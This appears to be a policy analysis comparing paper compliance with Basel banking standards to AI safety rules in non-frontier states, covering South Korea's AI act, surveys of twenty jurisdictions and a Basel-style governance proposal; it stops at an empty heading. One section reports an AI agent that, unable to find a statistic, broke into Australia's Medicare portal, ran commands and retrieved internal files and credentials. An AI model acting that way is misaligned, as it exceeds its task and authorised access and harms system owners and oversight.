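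The scores may be too crude for any of these tests. Nigeria's fairly good score, for example, did not rule out mock compliance. Governments also often reform supervision after a crisis, when their banks are still weak, which could hide a real benefit of the reforms. The studies give little support to the claim that a better score brings safer banks, but they don't show that strict enforcement is useless, because they don't measure enforcement directly.

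If even an honest effort to comply brings no benefit that economists can detect across 86 countries, a minister has little evidence with which to answer banks that object to raising capital. Paper compliance then becomes more likely, but it also does less damage than its critics fear. If enforcement does make banks safer but the data don't show it, paper compliance is more dangerous, and governments will still find it hard to see what they are giving up.

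### Can the full rules harm poorer economies?

Some critics argue that poorer countries would be wrong to comply in full. Gurrea-Martinez and Remolina (2019), in *The dark side of implementing Basel capital requirements*, object that higher requirements can reduce lending, which does more harm where many people have no access to finance and companies have few other sources of money. They accept that better-capitalised banks are more stable and that ignoring the Basel rules can damage confidence in a country.

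The bank in the example shows how this could happen. It has own funds of 100 and risk-weighted assets of 1,000, so its ratio is 10%, above the 8% minimum. Basel III's buffer raises the target to 10.5%, which requires own funds of 105. The bank can raise another 5 from shareholders, or it can cut its risk-weighted assets by about 48. Since company loans count in full and its government bonds count as zero, the quickest way to cut is to let 48 of company loans run out and buy government bonds with the money. In a rich country, a large company that loses its loan may be able to sell bonds instead, but a small manufacturer in a country without a working bond market may have to shrink.

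Gurrea-Martinez and Remolina also think the standards reflect the problems of the countries that dominate the committee. A regulator in a country where most people have no bank account may reasonably care more about extending credit than about the trading risks of global banks. They propose tax changes and regional committees within the Basel structure, so that the rules better reflect local conditions.

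Esho's speech contains the committee's usual reply. Between 2011 and 2017, the ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets at large European banks rose from 6.5% to 13.5%, and Esho says the committee has seen no evidence of harm to lending or growth in that period. The committee's evaluations found that better-capitalised banks lent more and that banks meeting Basel III could borrow and raise equity more cheaply. He argues that weak standards can increase growth for a while but tend to end in bank failures and a sharp fall in credit.

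The reply is more convincing about the long run than about the transition, and more convincing about Europe than about Tanzania. Healthy banks find it easier both to hold capital and to lend, so the fact that banks with more capital lend more does not prove that raising requirements increases lending. The evidence Esho cites also comes mainly from large international banks, whose customers have alternatives that small firms in poor countries lack. The official responsible for promoting Basel III is also not a neutral judge of its effects.

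Lending may fall less than the critics expect, because many banks in developing countries already report a lot of capital. Banks whose reported capital is real could meet a higher requirement without lending less, but strict enforcement could force banks with hidden losses to stop lending immediately.

A credit squeeze would also harm borrowers who have done nothing wrong, which Walter's account of bank lobbying and rescue bills leaves out. Countries can reduce this harm openly by phasing the rules in or adopting simpler ones, as Kenya did. A government that needs to claim the full standard is more likely to enforce the rules leniently in private. It may have a respectable reason, but an outsider will struggle to tell whether the regulator is protecting small firms or a minister's friends.

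## What AI safety rules have non-frontier states adopted?

Non-frontier states have published a great deal about AI, but little of it is binding. The binding rules mostly cover particular uses of AI rather than the models behind them. South Korea, the main exception, has a general AI law with duties for developers, although the government has put off most enforcement until at least January 2027.

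### Twenty jurisdictions and few binding rules

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. It counts a developer as frontier if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the sample includes France and Canada despite their being home to Mistral AI and Cohere. The sample also includes the European Union, although other countries import its standards.

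Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites for rules on general-purpose models. They looked for tests and audits, prohibitions and ways of detecting breaches, and duties to assess large-scale risks and report serious incidents. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a subclass such as generative AI, or if it responded to a risk specific to these models, such as help with biological weapons. Where a full search found nothing, they recorded an absence. AI models helped extract about four-fifths of the records. The researchers checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for every country.

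The search found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 (22%) are binding, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Binding provisions are even rarer for testing and auditing, at six of 136. Two of the six apply to the developer of a model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. (The paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty, which contradicts its count.) Ninety of the 136 allow or require organisations to assess themselves. Most provisions that name a test don't specify what counts as passing it. Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to report a serious incident.

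The survey names 144 bodies with a role in governing AI. Nearly four in five existed before AI became part of their work, including ministries, financial supervisors and data protection authorities. Only nine are dedicated AI regulators, and five of those are institutes with no enforcement powers. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on the results. National safety institutes have no enforcement powers, so they can report a dangerous ability but cannot make the developer fix it. Outside the EU, the only dedicated AI bodies with enforcement powers are two in the United Arab Emirates and a Kenyan office that exists only in a bill.

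Schwab and colleagues argue that this pattern "should not be read as a failed attempt" to govern models. A country that cannot license or tax a developer can still regulate the bank, court or ministry that uses the model, often through an authority that already supervises it. This argument is plausible for states that openly limit themselves to regulating local uses, just as Kenya's central bank openly left out parts of Basel II. It explains the institutes less well, because governments set them up to examine models but gave them no way to act on what they find. One possible reason is that the UK's institute tests models that companies choose to submit, and companies might submit fewer if it were a regulator.

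The results don't represent all non-frontier states. The researchers chose the sample partly for the languages they could read, and it includes no low-income country. They also based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which helps the EU rank as the most complete. They left out defence and national security.

### Law, guidance or nothing

The twenty jurisdictions were at very different stages when the survey ended in July 2026:

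| Position | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| General AI law with duties for model developers | European Union (whose law also applies in France and Germany), South Korea |
| Some binding provisions, mostly in laws on particular sectors or crimes | Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Peru, Singapore, Taiwan, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom |
| Guidance, codes or strategies, but no binding provisions | Israel, Japan, Kenya, Switzerland |
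| Only a bill before the legislature | Chile, Nigeria |
| Nothing on general-purpose AI | South Africa |

Schwab and colleagues count ten countries with no binding provisions of their own, but they name only nine: France, Germany and the seven in the last three rows. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, but its data protection law still applies to AI systems that handle personal data.

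The most demanding drafts outside the EU come from Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. Their bills, none of which has passed, would require developers to assess the risks of their models. Japan and Singapore, which have more developed AI industries, prefer voluntary methods. A strict bill places few demands on a government until it becomes law, so this contrast may reflect differences in what governments draft more than differences in their willingness to regulate.

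Six of these states show how much the rules differ in practice:

| State | Main source of its rules | Who has to act | Who is in charge | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Its own AI act, similar in part to the EU's | Developers and firms that use AI | Science ministry | Up to 30 million won ($20,300) |
| Brazil | Resolutions of its judicial council and electoral court, criminal law | Courts, distributors of campaign material | The bodies that issued the rules | Corrective orders in the courts |
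| India | Amended internet rules, voluntary guidelines | Online platforms | IT ministry | Loss of legal immunity |
| Kenya | Strategy and code of practice, with a bill pending | Nobody yet | A commissioner, if the bill passes | None yet |
| Chile | Stalled bill modelled on the EU's act | Nobody yet | Consumer agency, through recommendations | None yet |
| Japan | Ministry guidance and purchasing rules | Suppliers to the government | Ministries | Possible loss of contracts |

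### South Korea's general law

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, together with a decree that fills in the details. The act sets different rules for three kinds of AI, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Providers of generative AI must tell users they are dealing with AI and label realistic fakes. Firms offering "high-impact" AI must manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce the models' risks. Foreign firms above certain thresholds, such as a million daily users in Korea, must appoint a local representative.

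Korea's labelling duties largely match the EU's. Its duties on the largest models also resemble the EU's, but the test for which models they cover is much harder to meet. The threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's, and the model must also use state-of-the-art technology and have a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be presumed to fall under the EU's duties but would not fall under Korea's.

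*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the government believed in January that no existing model anywhere met the Korean conditions. The government also said that no domestic service counted as high-impact, because it reserved that category for fully automated systems in critical sectors. On the government's reading, two of the act's three sets of duties applied to nobody at first. Newer models may have crossed the threshold since.

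The Ministry of Science and ICT, which also promotes the AI industry, enforces the act. In December 2025 it rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised to suspend fines, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The grace period lasts at least a year, and officials have said they may extend it. Until it ends, the ministry will generally investigate or fine firms only in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. After that, it can fine a firm only for ignoring an order to correct a breach, and the maximum of 30 million won is trivial for a large developer. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

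This grace period is a form of forbearance, but the ministry announced it in advance. Foreign investors and governments can therefore find out that firms currently face little risk of punishment, whereas depositors in a bank with hidden losses get no such warning. A grace period can also be legitimate, since firms need time to work out what a new law requires.

The ministry will need more people if it wants to enforce the act afterwards. South Korea's AI safety institute has six technical evaluators, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to the business daily Edaily (*AI Safety Evaluators: 200 in the UK, 34 in the US, Just Six in Korea*, 2026). The National Information Society Agency, which helps run the high-impact rules, has assigned eight people to them, all of whom have other duties (Choi, *All Eight Staff on High-Impact AI Hold Other Posts*, 2026). The agency's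 plan puts this work at about 30%. If that means 30% of each person's time, the eight amount to fewer than three full-time posts.

The ministry plans to spend 27.4 billion won, or 0.3% of its budget, on AI safety and trust in 2027, and 6.149 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure. The figures in *AI Breaches and Hacking Continue* (Park 2026) come from a ruling-party lawmaker who wants more safety spending. The ratio of 224 to 1 overstates the neglect of safety, because chips cost far more than inspectors, and a single purchase of computing hardware accounts for 3.85 trillion won. Safety spending is due to rise by 36%, but the budget for performance and infrastructure is growing three times as fast.

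Parliament may change the act before the ministry starts to enforce it. *From Managing High-Risk AI to Easing Labels* (Ahn, 2026) counts nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and control models that threaten national security. Another would drop the labelling duty for simple edits such as colour correction. The ministry has also promised a safety plan for December, according to Edaily's report on the October parliamentary audit (2026).

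### Brazil and India

Brazil has 18 binding provisions, more than any other jurisdiction in the survey except the EU, but its general AI bill has been before the legislature for more than three years. The provisions in force come from Brazilian institutions that regulate their own fields. A 2025 resolution of the National Council of Justice, which governs the courts, requires audits of the impact assessments for court AI. Courts must also report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours, and the council can order corrections. The electoral court's rules on synthetic campaign material apply to whoever distributes it.

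Neither resolution requires a developer to assess its model, so we can infer little about frontier AI from Brazil's high count. The judicial rules may still work well for their own purpose, because the council already has authority over the courts. The resolution also has a deadline and a consequence, which most reporting rules in the survey lack. But one part of the state reports to another, so outsiders may not learn what went wrong.

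Only one of India's nine relevant documents, its internet rules, is binding. As amended in February 2026, the rules require online platforms to report certain illegal material made with AI. A platform that fails to act loses its legal immunity for what users post, which could be a serious penalty. The rules don't apply to the developer of the AI model.

India's 2025 guidelines for AI are voluntary. They propose a national database of AI incidents in which reporting would carry no threat of punishment. A central bank committee similarly recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage financial firms to disclose problems. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that presents the absence of penalties as a deliberate choice. Firms hide incidents when they expect to suffer for reporting them, so this approach removes one reason for silence, but it gives reluctant firms no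 strong reason to report.

### Kenya, Chile and Japan

Kenya has a national AI strategy and a code of practice, but no binding provisions on general-purpose AI. A bill from February 2026, which has not yet passed, would require developers to assess risks and would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. The regulator would accredit outside auditors, an arrangement that Schwab and colleagues trace to financial and standards regulation. Other laws can still stop a harmful system. Kenya's High Court, for example, suspended a national biometric identity scheme because it violated privacy rights.

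Of the six, Chile's bill most clearly copies a foreign model. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government's revised text is closely modelled on the EU's AI Act, and that academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Chile may therefore openly decline to pass a European-style law rather than adopt one only on paper.

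A recommendation seems to have achieved more in Chile, where the national consumer agency advised firms to be open about their use of AI. Companies resisted at first, but according to one of the experts, chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. This change is easy for customers to see and costs firms little, so it doesn't show that a recommendation could also get firms to pay for expensive safety tests.

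Japan has no binding provisions in the survey either, but its guidance may carry more force than a count of binding laws would show. A 2026 guideline tells ministries to check generative AI systems before use and again after a major model update. Suppliers that want government contracts have to follow it. A Japanese expert told the researchers that firms understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Similarly, a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's AI guidance risks losing its licence.

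### Do firms comply?

Schwab and colleagues recorded what the rules require but not what firms do. They didn't check whether anyone files the required reports or whether authorities respond, and they list these questions first among those for further research. Their examples from Chile, Japan and the United Arab Emirates come from a few experts, not a systematic comparison of firms.

*'Interpretation Gaps' Throughout the AI Basic Act* (Cho, 2026) reports that the South Korean ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions about the law by September 2026. Of these, 212 concerned transparency and 117 concerned whether a system was high-impact. Some firms evidently take the act seriously enough to ask about it, even though they face almost no risk of a fine. But a firm may also ask because it hopes to be exempt, and the figures don't show what firms did with the answers.

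The questions also show that vague rules are hard to comply with. The guidelines let firms mark AI-made content invisibly if they also tell users about it in words at least once. Lawyers disagree about when an effect on people's rights is "significant" enough to make a system high-impact. In November, a lawyer at a large Seoul firm complained that it was still unclear who has which duties (Kim, 2026, *How Far Does High-Impact AI Extend?*). An inspector would therefore struggle to prove a breach, and an honest firm could commit one by accident.

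### What Nigerian lawyers expect

Nigeria so far has only a national AI policy and a bill, so there is no AI law to enforce. Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026), in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, asked lawyers there how well regulators could handle one. They posted an online questionnaire in a WhatsApp group of about 400 lawyers who had qualified between 2005 and 2007, and 27 replied between February and June 2024. In December they held a discussion with seven more lawyers from fields such as insurance and financial technology.

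Respondents repeatedly worried about weak enforcement. They thought regulators understood too little about AI, and one wrote that "you cannot regulate what you do not understand". Okoro and colleagues note that Nigeria has struggled to enforce complex laws on the environment, cybersecurity and intellectual property. They fear that AI provisions could likewise go unused because agencies lack the will, money or technical knowledge.

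The lawyers also doubted that imported rules would fit. One member of the discussion group worked for a multinational whose AI policy came from the parent company, with no changes for Nigeria. Another worked for a financial technology firm that relied heavily on AI but had no formal AI policy. Participants generally wanted rules that draw on foreign experience but account for Nigeria's patchy infrastructure and weak institutions.

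These are opinions from a small group. Only about 7% of the invited lawyers answered, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI or worried about it. The study included no interviews with regulators, and most of the answers predate the current bill. The study also includes a counterexample. In 2024, a large bank had to pay a fine of hundreds of thousands of dollars for breaking Nigeria's data protection law. Nigerian authorities can evidently enforce a technical law in some cases, perhaps more easily when they can punish a local firm.

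### Why write their own rules?

No country from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024 and is the only binding international treaty on AI. Eleven states from outside the Council did, of which five were Latin American and the rest were rich. Cameroon and Ghana joined the drafting committee as observers only after it had adopted the text. Poorer countries outside the Basel Committee were in much the same position when they received a finished standard.

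Another argument is that local dangers differ. Okoro and colleagues cite a cancer-diagnosis company whose experience shows that models developed with Western data do poorly on African patients unless they are retrained with local data. A Californian developer's model could pass every test for biological weapons and cyberattacks without the developer discovering this. Local regulators have more reason to look for such failures, and can require hospitals to test a system on local patients before using it.

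Governments also have economic reasons. In *Deputy Prime Minister Bae: 'No' to Slowing AI* (Park 2026), South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, argues that a country trying to catch up should not slow down just because the leaders might. He wants fast development with working brakes. This is a reasonable objection to copying a rule written for richer competitors, but a minister responsible for both the industry and its regulation can also use it to justify almost any delay in enforcement.

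The analyst Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks countries without frontier developers should focus on how people use AI. In his view, these countries' attempts to constrain frontier development never had much effect and are now counterproductive. Most of the rules in the survey already fit this advice, since they apply to users, platforms and government suppliers.

But local rules cannot cover every risk. Whether a model can produce sexual images of children, for example, depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer controls. For such risks, non-frontier states need developers to apply the same safeguards everywhere. Schwab and colleagues cite two opposing views on whether they will. One is that they will, because the EU's code of practice requires safeguards in the model itself and making a different version for each market would cost too much.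 The other is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give full safety documentation only to European customers. Both could be true, in which case a hospital in Nairobi would get a model with the EU's required safeguards but not the full safety documentation.

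## How far does the evidence from banking carry over to AI?

The banking evidence carries over fairly well to AI rules that bind local organisations, such as a hospital in Nairobi that uses a model. It carries over less well to rules that bind model developers, because most of them are abroad and have few of the local ties that protected weak banks in Angola and Vietnam.

### Who has proposed Basel as a model?

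People who recommend Basel as a model for AI have mostly focused on how the Basel Committee's members reached agreement, and have said little about countries outside the committee that adopted the rules without applying them.

In January 2024 Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee and governor of the Bank of Spain, called international coordination on financial stability "really remarkable" and suggested that governments could draw on it for AI. According to Fortune, he thought nobody could solve the challenges of AI "without a common international agreement". His remarks were about how governments agree on rules and did not address whether they enforce them afterwards.

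*Scaling and Sustaining Standards* (2023), a case study of Basel meant to inform standards for AI and biosecurity, is more cautious. It attributes the Basel Committee's success to years of consultation, pressure from the United States, and earlier bank failures that convinced governments of the danger. It advises against rushing into a Basel-like standard for AI before governments agree on the risks. It acknowledges that compliance with the Basel rules varied between countries, and that the committee does little to secure compliance after it publishes a standard. But it treats countries' freedom to choose which parts of Basel III to adopt mainly as something that helps compliance, and its main lessons don't cover governments that only pretend to comply.

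The most detailed proposal comes from Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. It covers the models that developers use inside their own companies, which are often more capable than the ones they sell, and gives each of six banking mechanisms a counterpart:

| In banking | Mehta's counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Capital requirements weighted by risk | More testing, auditing and isolation for riskier models |
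| Stricter rules for the largest global banks | Stricter rules for the most important developers |
| Extra capital in a credit boom | Tighter controls when AI capabilities advance quickly |
| Public disclosure | Published figures on computing, safety tests and incidents |
| Plans for winding up a failing bank | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model |
| Central banks' technical staff | A government unit that can check developers' claims itself |

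In place of risk-weighted assets, Mehta would weight the computing that went into a model by how much damage the model could do:

compute at risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. A model with effective training compute of 10²⁶ operations, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5 would score 4 × 10²⁵. Developers of higher-scoring models would have to accept more testing and independent auditing.

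A developer that rated the same model's autonomy at 0.4 would halve the score. Mehta expects developers to try this, just as banks chose favourable assumptions for their own risk models, and proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits in response. An examiner who doubts a bank's capital ratio can check the loans and recalculate it, as in the earlier example, where 10% became 5.5%. But Mehta concedes that AI has no balance sheet to audit in this way, and no market where business partners constantly reprice a developer's risk. Both gaps make compliance harder to monitor, so mock compliance should be easier than in banking.

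Mehta also worries that countries without rules could become havens, and suggests a public dashboard to track each country's progress. A similar dashboard for banking, if it counted published rules, would have shown Angola making excellent progress between 2014 and 2016, when it drafted 41 banking regulations. Mehta addresses developers that game the measures, but assumes that major developers will broadly comply and doesn't consider governments that adopt rules only on paper.

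Work based on international bodies outside banking addresses the problem more directly. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, discuss an organisation that would set AI standards and perhaps monitor compliance. They note that the bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering sometimes check whether states enforce the rules, which the Basel Committee's peer reviews don't do.

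### What banking and AI have in common

In both fields, a few governments write the rules and many others import them. GEG & BSG's *Mind the Gap* (2018), a policy brief from the Oxford project on the Basel rules, notes that many countries adopted the rules without having a say in them. Most countries without frontier AI developers have had no more say in the EU's AI Act or California's law.

Expertise is also scarce in both fields, and probably scarcer in AI. A central bank in a poor country can hire accountants, and the skills needed to check a loan file have changed little in decades. Few people anywhere know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and AI developers want to hire them too. If South Korea has only six technical evaluators, a much poorer state may have none.

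Compliance costs fall on a few organisations, while the benefits are spread widely. Suppose a regulator makes a bank withdraw an AI system that wrongly refuses loans. The bank has to pay for a replacement at once, but the applicants who now get their loans may never know the regulator helped them. The bank therefore has more reason to lobby than the applicants do, as weak banks did over capital rules.

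The comparison between banking and AI is weakest where countries adopt rules as a signal to outsiders. Governments adopted the Basel rules partly to impress investors, rating agencies and the IMF, according to a policy network, the Global Solutions Initiative, that summarized the Oxford research. It is much less clear that investors look for AI safety rules. South Korea's government advertised how leniently it would enforce its AI act, presumably because it thought firms would welcome that.

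If outside pressure to adopt AI standards is weaker than it was in banking, the banking evidence suggests that more governments will openly refuse them and fewer will adopt them only on paper. Walter found the same with accounting standards, which many governments declined to adopt in full. Open refusal would fit the small number of binding AI rules so far, although many governments may just be waiting to see what others do.

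### Where AI differs from banking

Most of the developers that an AI law would bind are based abroad, which gives regulators one less reason to be lenient. Nigeria's regulator spared weak banks partly because they employed many people, whereas a fine on an American developer would put few Nigerian jobs at risk.

But distance also removes much of the regulator's power. A bank supervisor can send inspectors to a branch and withdraw its licence, while an AI regulator may be able to test a foreign model only as an ordinary customer would. Mehta proposes giving such tests less weight when measuring how thoroughly outsiders have examined a model. Under the paper's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours of fully independent testing count as 200 if testers have only the public interface, and as the full 1,000 if they can see the model's internals. A developer can also leave a small market if the demands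 become expensive. So if rules on foreign developers go unenforced, the cause is more likely to be a regulator who cannot act than a minister protecting a friend.

Some AI safeguards work abroad without local enforcement. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and customers use it over the internet. If the developer, to satisfy the EU, trains the model to refuse help with biological weapons, the model may well refuse users in Accra too, even if Ghana has no such rule. Banking offers much less of this protection. DBS's stricter accounts in Singapore did not stop Thai Danu from reporting a healthy balance sheet in Thailand. With hosted models, developers could meet a country's rule even if nobody there enforces it, so adopting the rule only on paper would do less damage.

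However, the developer chooses those safeguards with its home regulator in mind. They may fail in languages that the developer hardly tested, and the host state has no say if the home government relaxes its demands.

Open-weight models make enforcement harder because anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model on their own machines and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The host regulator can't rely on the developer to control the model, and has to find and inspect every local organisation that has altered it. This makes monitoring more expensive. It can also expose the regulator to the same political pressure as in banking, because these organisations are local and may have friends in government. A capability can become hard to control quickly. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier were already widely available.

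The frontier powers also disagree, so there is no single text to copy. A government that dislikes the EU's duties can openly follow the lighter American approach, so it has less need to pretend to comply. But outsiders will find it harder to notice what a government has left out. Anyone can compare a national bank regulation with the Basel text, but a Korean duty that looks like a European one can apply to far fewer models because its computing threshold is ten times higher. Mehta considers full agreement unrealistic but thinks a common minimum among the United States, the EU and a third major power would do a lot to deter firms from seeking out lenient rules. Such a minimum would probably put more pressure on other states to adopt it, and so make them more tempted to adopt it only on paper.

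No lender currently makes AI safety rules a condition of its loans. The IMF and the World Bank did this with some banking rules, and such conditions helped produce Tanzania's 1991 banking law, which was barely enforced. Without them, countries should pass fewer AI laws that nobody at home wants. The effect may be modest, because the Oxford researchers found that direct pressure from the two lenders was weaker than people had assumed.

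Other conditions could replace loans. Ho and colleagues suggest that states might have to join an international regime to get advanced models or computing power. They also suggest that states could ban AI imports from countries without certification, much as some close their airspace to flights from countries without aviation certification. A state that needed foreign chips could then be in the same position as Angola, whose banks needed foreign partners, and might respond the same way.

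Finally, AI standards can go out of date within months, whereas the Basel Committee's members are still implementing a package from 2017. According to Mehta, AI capabilities advance in cycles of weeks to quarters. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Part of the saving comes from algorithms that need less computing, so a future model could have today's most dangerous abilities and still fall below a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

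A state that copies the threshold and spends three years hiring inspectors could therefore enforce it honestly and still miss the models that matter. The rule would have almost as little effect as one the regulator ignored. Pakistan and Tanzania had many years to start applying more seriously the banking rules they had adopted on paper, but AI regulators may have to start again each time the standard changes.

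### When would paper compliance abroad do harm?

Paper compliance in countries without frontier developers might not matter much if the countries that have them supervise them well. There are few leading developers, and if one removes a dangerous ability from a model at home, a customer in Ghana won't have access to it either. Banking gives this view some support. NCAER's *Basel Committee at 50* reports that the committee's members oversee more than 90% of global banking assets, so even widespread paper compliance among non-members would involve less than 10% of those assets.

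This argument works well for hosted models and for dangers such as help with biological weapons, which depend mainly on how the developer trains and restricts the model. But it assumes that home regulators do their job. The EU's enforcement powers are new, and the American federal framework is voluntary. Even good oversight at home would leave several problems unsolved.

One is local misuse. A ministry could use a legal model to decide welfare claims in a language that the developer barely tested, and wrongly cut off thousands of people. The developer's home regulator focuses on catastrophes and has little reason to notice. Criminals can also use a country with weak enforcement as a base. Ho and colleagues argue that national regulation may fail to control the risks even within a state's own territory, because people can use AI products across borders and the damage can also cross borders.

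Developers could also move computing to a country where rules exist only on paper. The Basel Committee dealt with a similar problem in its first agreement, which divided the supervision of international banks between home and host regulators. Moving a data centre would not exempt a developer from the AI Act if it still sold the model in the EU. The move would help more with a model the developer never sells. Mehta counts models used only inside a company among the least regulated, because most rules take effect when a developer releases a product.

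A rule that exists only on paper can also be worse than no rule if people believe it is enforced. A hospital director who thinks the regulator has checked a diagnostic system may skip tests that the hospital might otherwise have run. Governments can make the same mistake, as Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand did when they deregulated their banks without making sure that regulators applied the new capital rules. An unenforced AI safety law could similarly lead a parliament to let agencies automate more decisions. Mehta acknowledges that even the proposed Basel-style measures could give false assurance, and that AI has no equivalent of a central bank that can inject money into a failing financial system.

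### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

The host state may also never hear of a serious incident. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not know about the break-in until September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes this as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

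According to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI had given the agent the harmless task of finding out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When the agent couldn't find the figure, it discovered a way into the non-public part of the site, ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records. The company later identified activity affecting three other Australian health and crime statistics bodies, most of which seems to have been less serious.

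The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. Safeguards built into a product for European or American customers therefore could not have protected Australia, and an Australian rule that applied only to models on sale in the country would not have covered this model.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

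| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach after reviewing old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, find the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its system |
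| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have learned of the breach |

The government's coordination was slow, but 83 days had passed before OpenAI sent its email, at least 29 of them after the company had recorded the breach. As far as the published timeline shows, the agency had no warning from its own systems. It began to investigate only after reading the email.

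Australia also depended on OpenAI to find out what the agent had done. In the September email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. By the end of the month, the company's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but for almost three weeks the government had relied on an account that turned out to be wrong on this point.

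*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, an inquiry by the prime minister's department, concludes that developers have the clearest view of how their models behave and that OpenAI's first disclosure was inadequate. It recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines. In November the government announced that it would require firms to report AI breaches and create a regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the plan includes "significant penalties".

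A reporting duty would give developers a stronger reason to report incidents, and a deadline would have made OpenAI's month of silence a clear offence. But a regulator can punish a late report only if it learns that an incident took place. In June, July and August 2026, an Australian regulator would not have known to ask for a report, because nobody in the government seems to have known about the breach.

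The review also advises Australia to attract research and training by frontier developers to gain leverage over them. This could work, since a developer with staff and data centres in the country has more to lose there. It could also recreate the problem Nigeria had with its banks, because a government that has courted a large investor will hesitate to punish it.

Australia already had some leverage over OpenAI, which apologised, promised money for the country's cyber defences and set up a local task force. The company's chief strategy officer flew to Sydney for a parliamentary inquiry, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not appear (Pearlman 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). A small, poor country could copy Australia's reporting law word for word, but a developer would have much less reason to answer its questions.

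## Which AI safety rules are likely to exist on paper only, and where?

The AI rules most likely to exist only on paper are those that would cost an important local firm a lot of money and that outsiders cannot easily check. These include checks on who rents computing power in states that host large data centres, and tests for dangerous abilities in states that back a national AI developer. Firms will probably obey rules that only require them to publish a document. These predictions are inferences from the banking evidence, because few AI safety duties outside the EU are binding and most of those are too new to show how regulators will apply them.

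### What four duties cost, and how outsiders could check them

A government deciding whether to apply a rule will consider who has to pay, how easily outsiders can check, what the state gains from having the rule, and what it loses if outsiders discover that nobody applies it. The answers differ a lot between four common duties:

| Duty | Who pays if the state enforces it | What an outsider must do to check | What the state gains by adopting it | What it loses if outsiders find out it is empty |
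|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety document | The developer or deployer, in staff time | Open a web page to see that it exists, test the model to see that it is true | A modern-looking rule at low cost | Little |
| Report incidents | The firm, through lawsuits and lost customers | Discover an incident that nobody reported | An answer to public anger after a scandal | Public trust |
| Test models for dangerous abilities and fix the problems | The developer, through delay or a weaker product | Run expert tests with deep access to the model | Credibility abroad for its AI industry | Foreign customers |
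| Secure data centres and check their customers | Data centre owners and their lenders | Count the chips on site and trace who owns each customer | Imported chips and foreign investment | The supply of chips |

Walter expected mock compliance where rules are both costly to follow and hard to monitor, as the last two duties are. But governments have a reason to pretend to comply only when someone abroad wants the rule. The US government can stop the supply of chips, so the pressure to check data centre customers is strong. Pressure to test models comes mainly from possible foreign buyers and is probably weaker.

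It is harder to predict whether incident reporting rules will exist only on paper, because filling in a form takes little work but admitting a mistake can seriously harm a firm. Schwab and colleagues found that reporting duties in the twenty jurisdictions they studied mostly use channels that governments built for other purposes. They also found no general duty to report near misses, so a firm whose AI system almost caused a disaster can often stay silent without breaking any rule.

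### Predictions for four kinds of state

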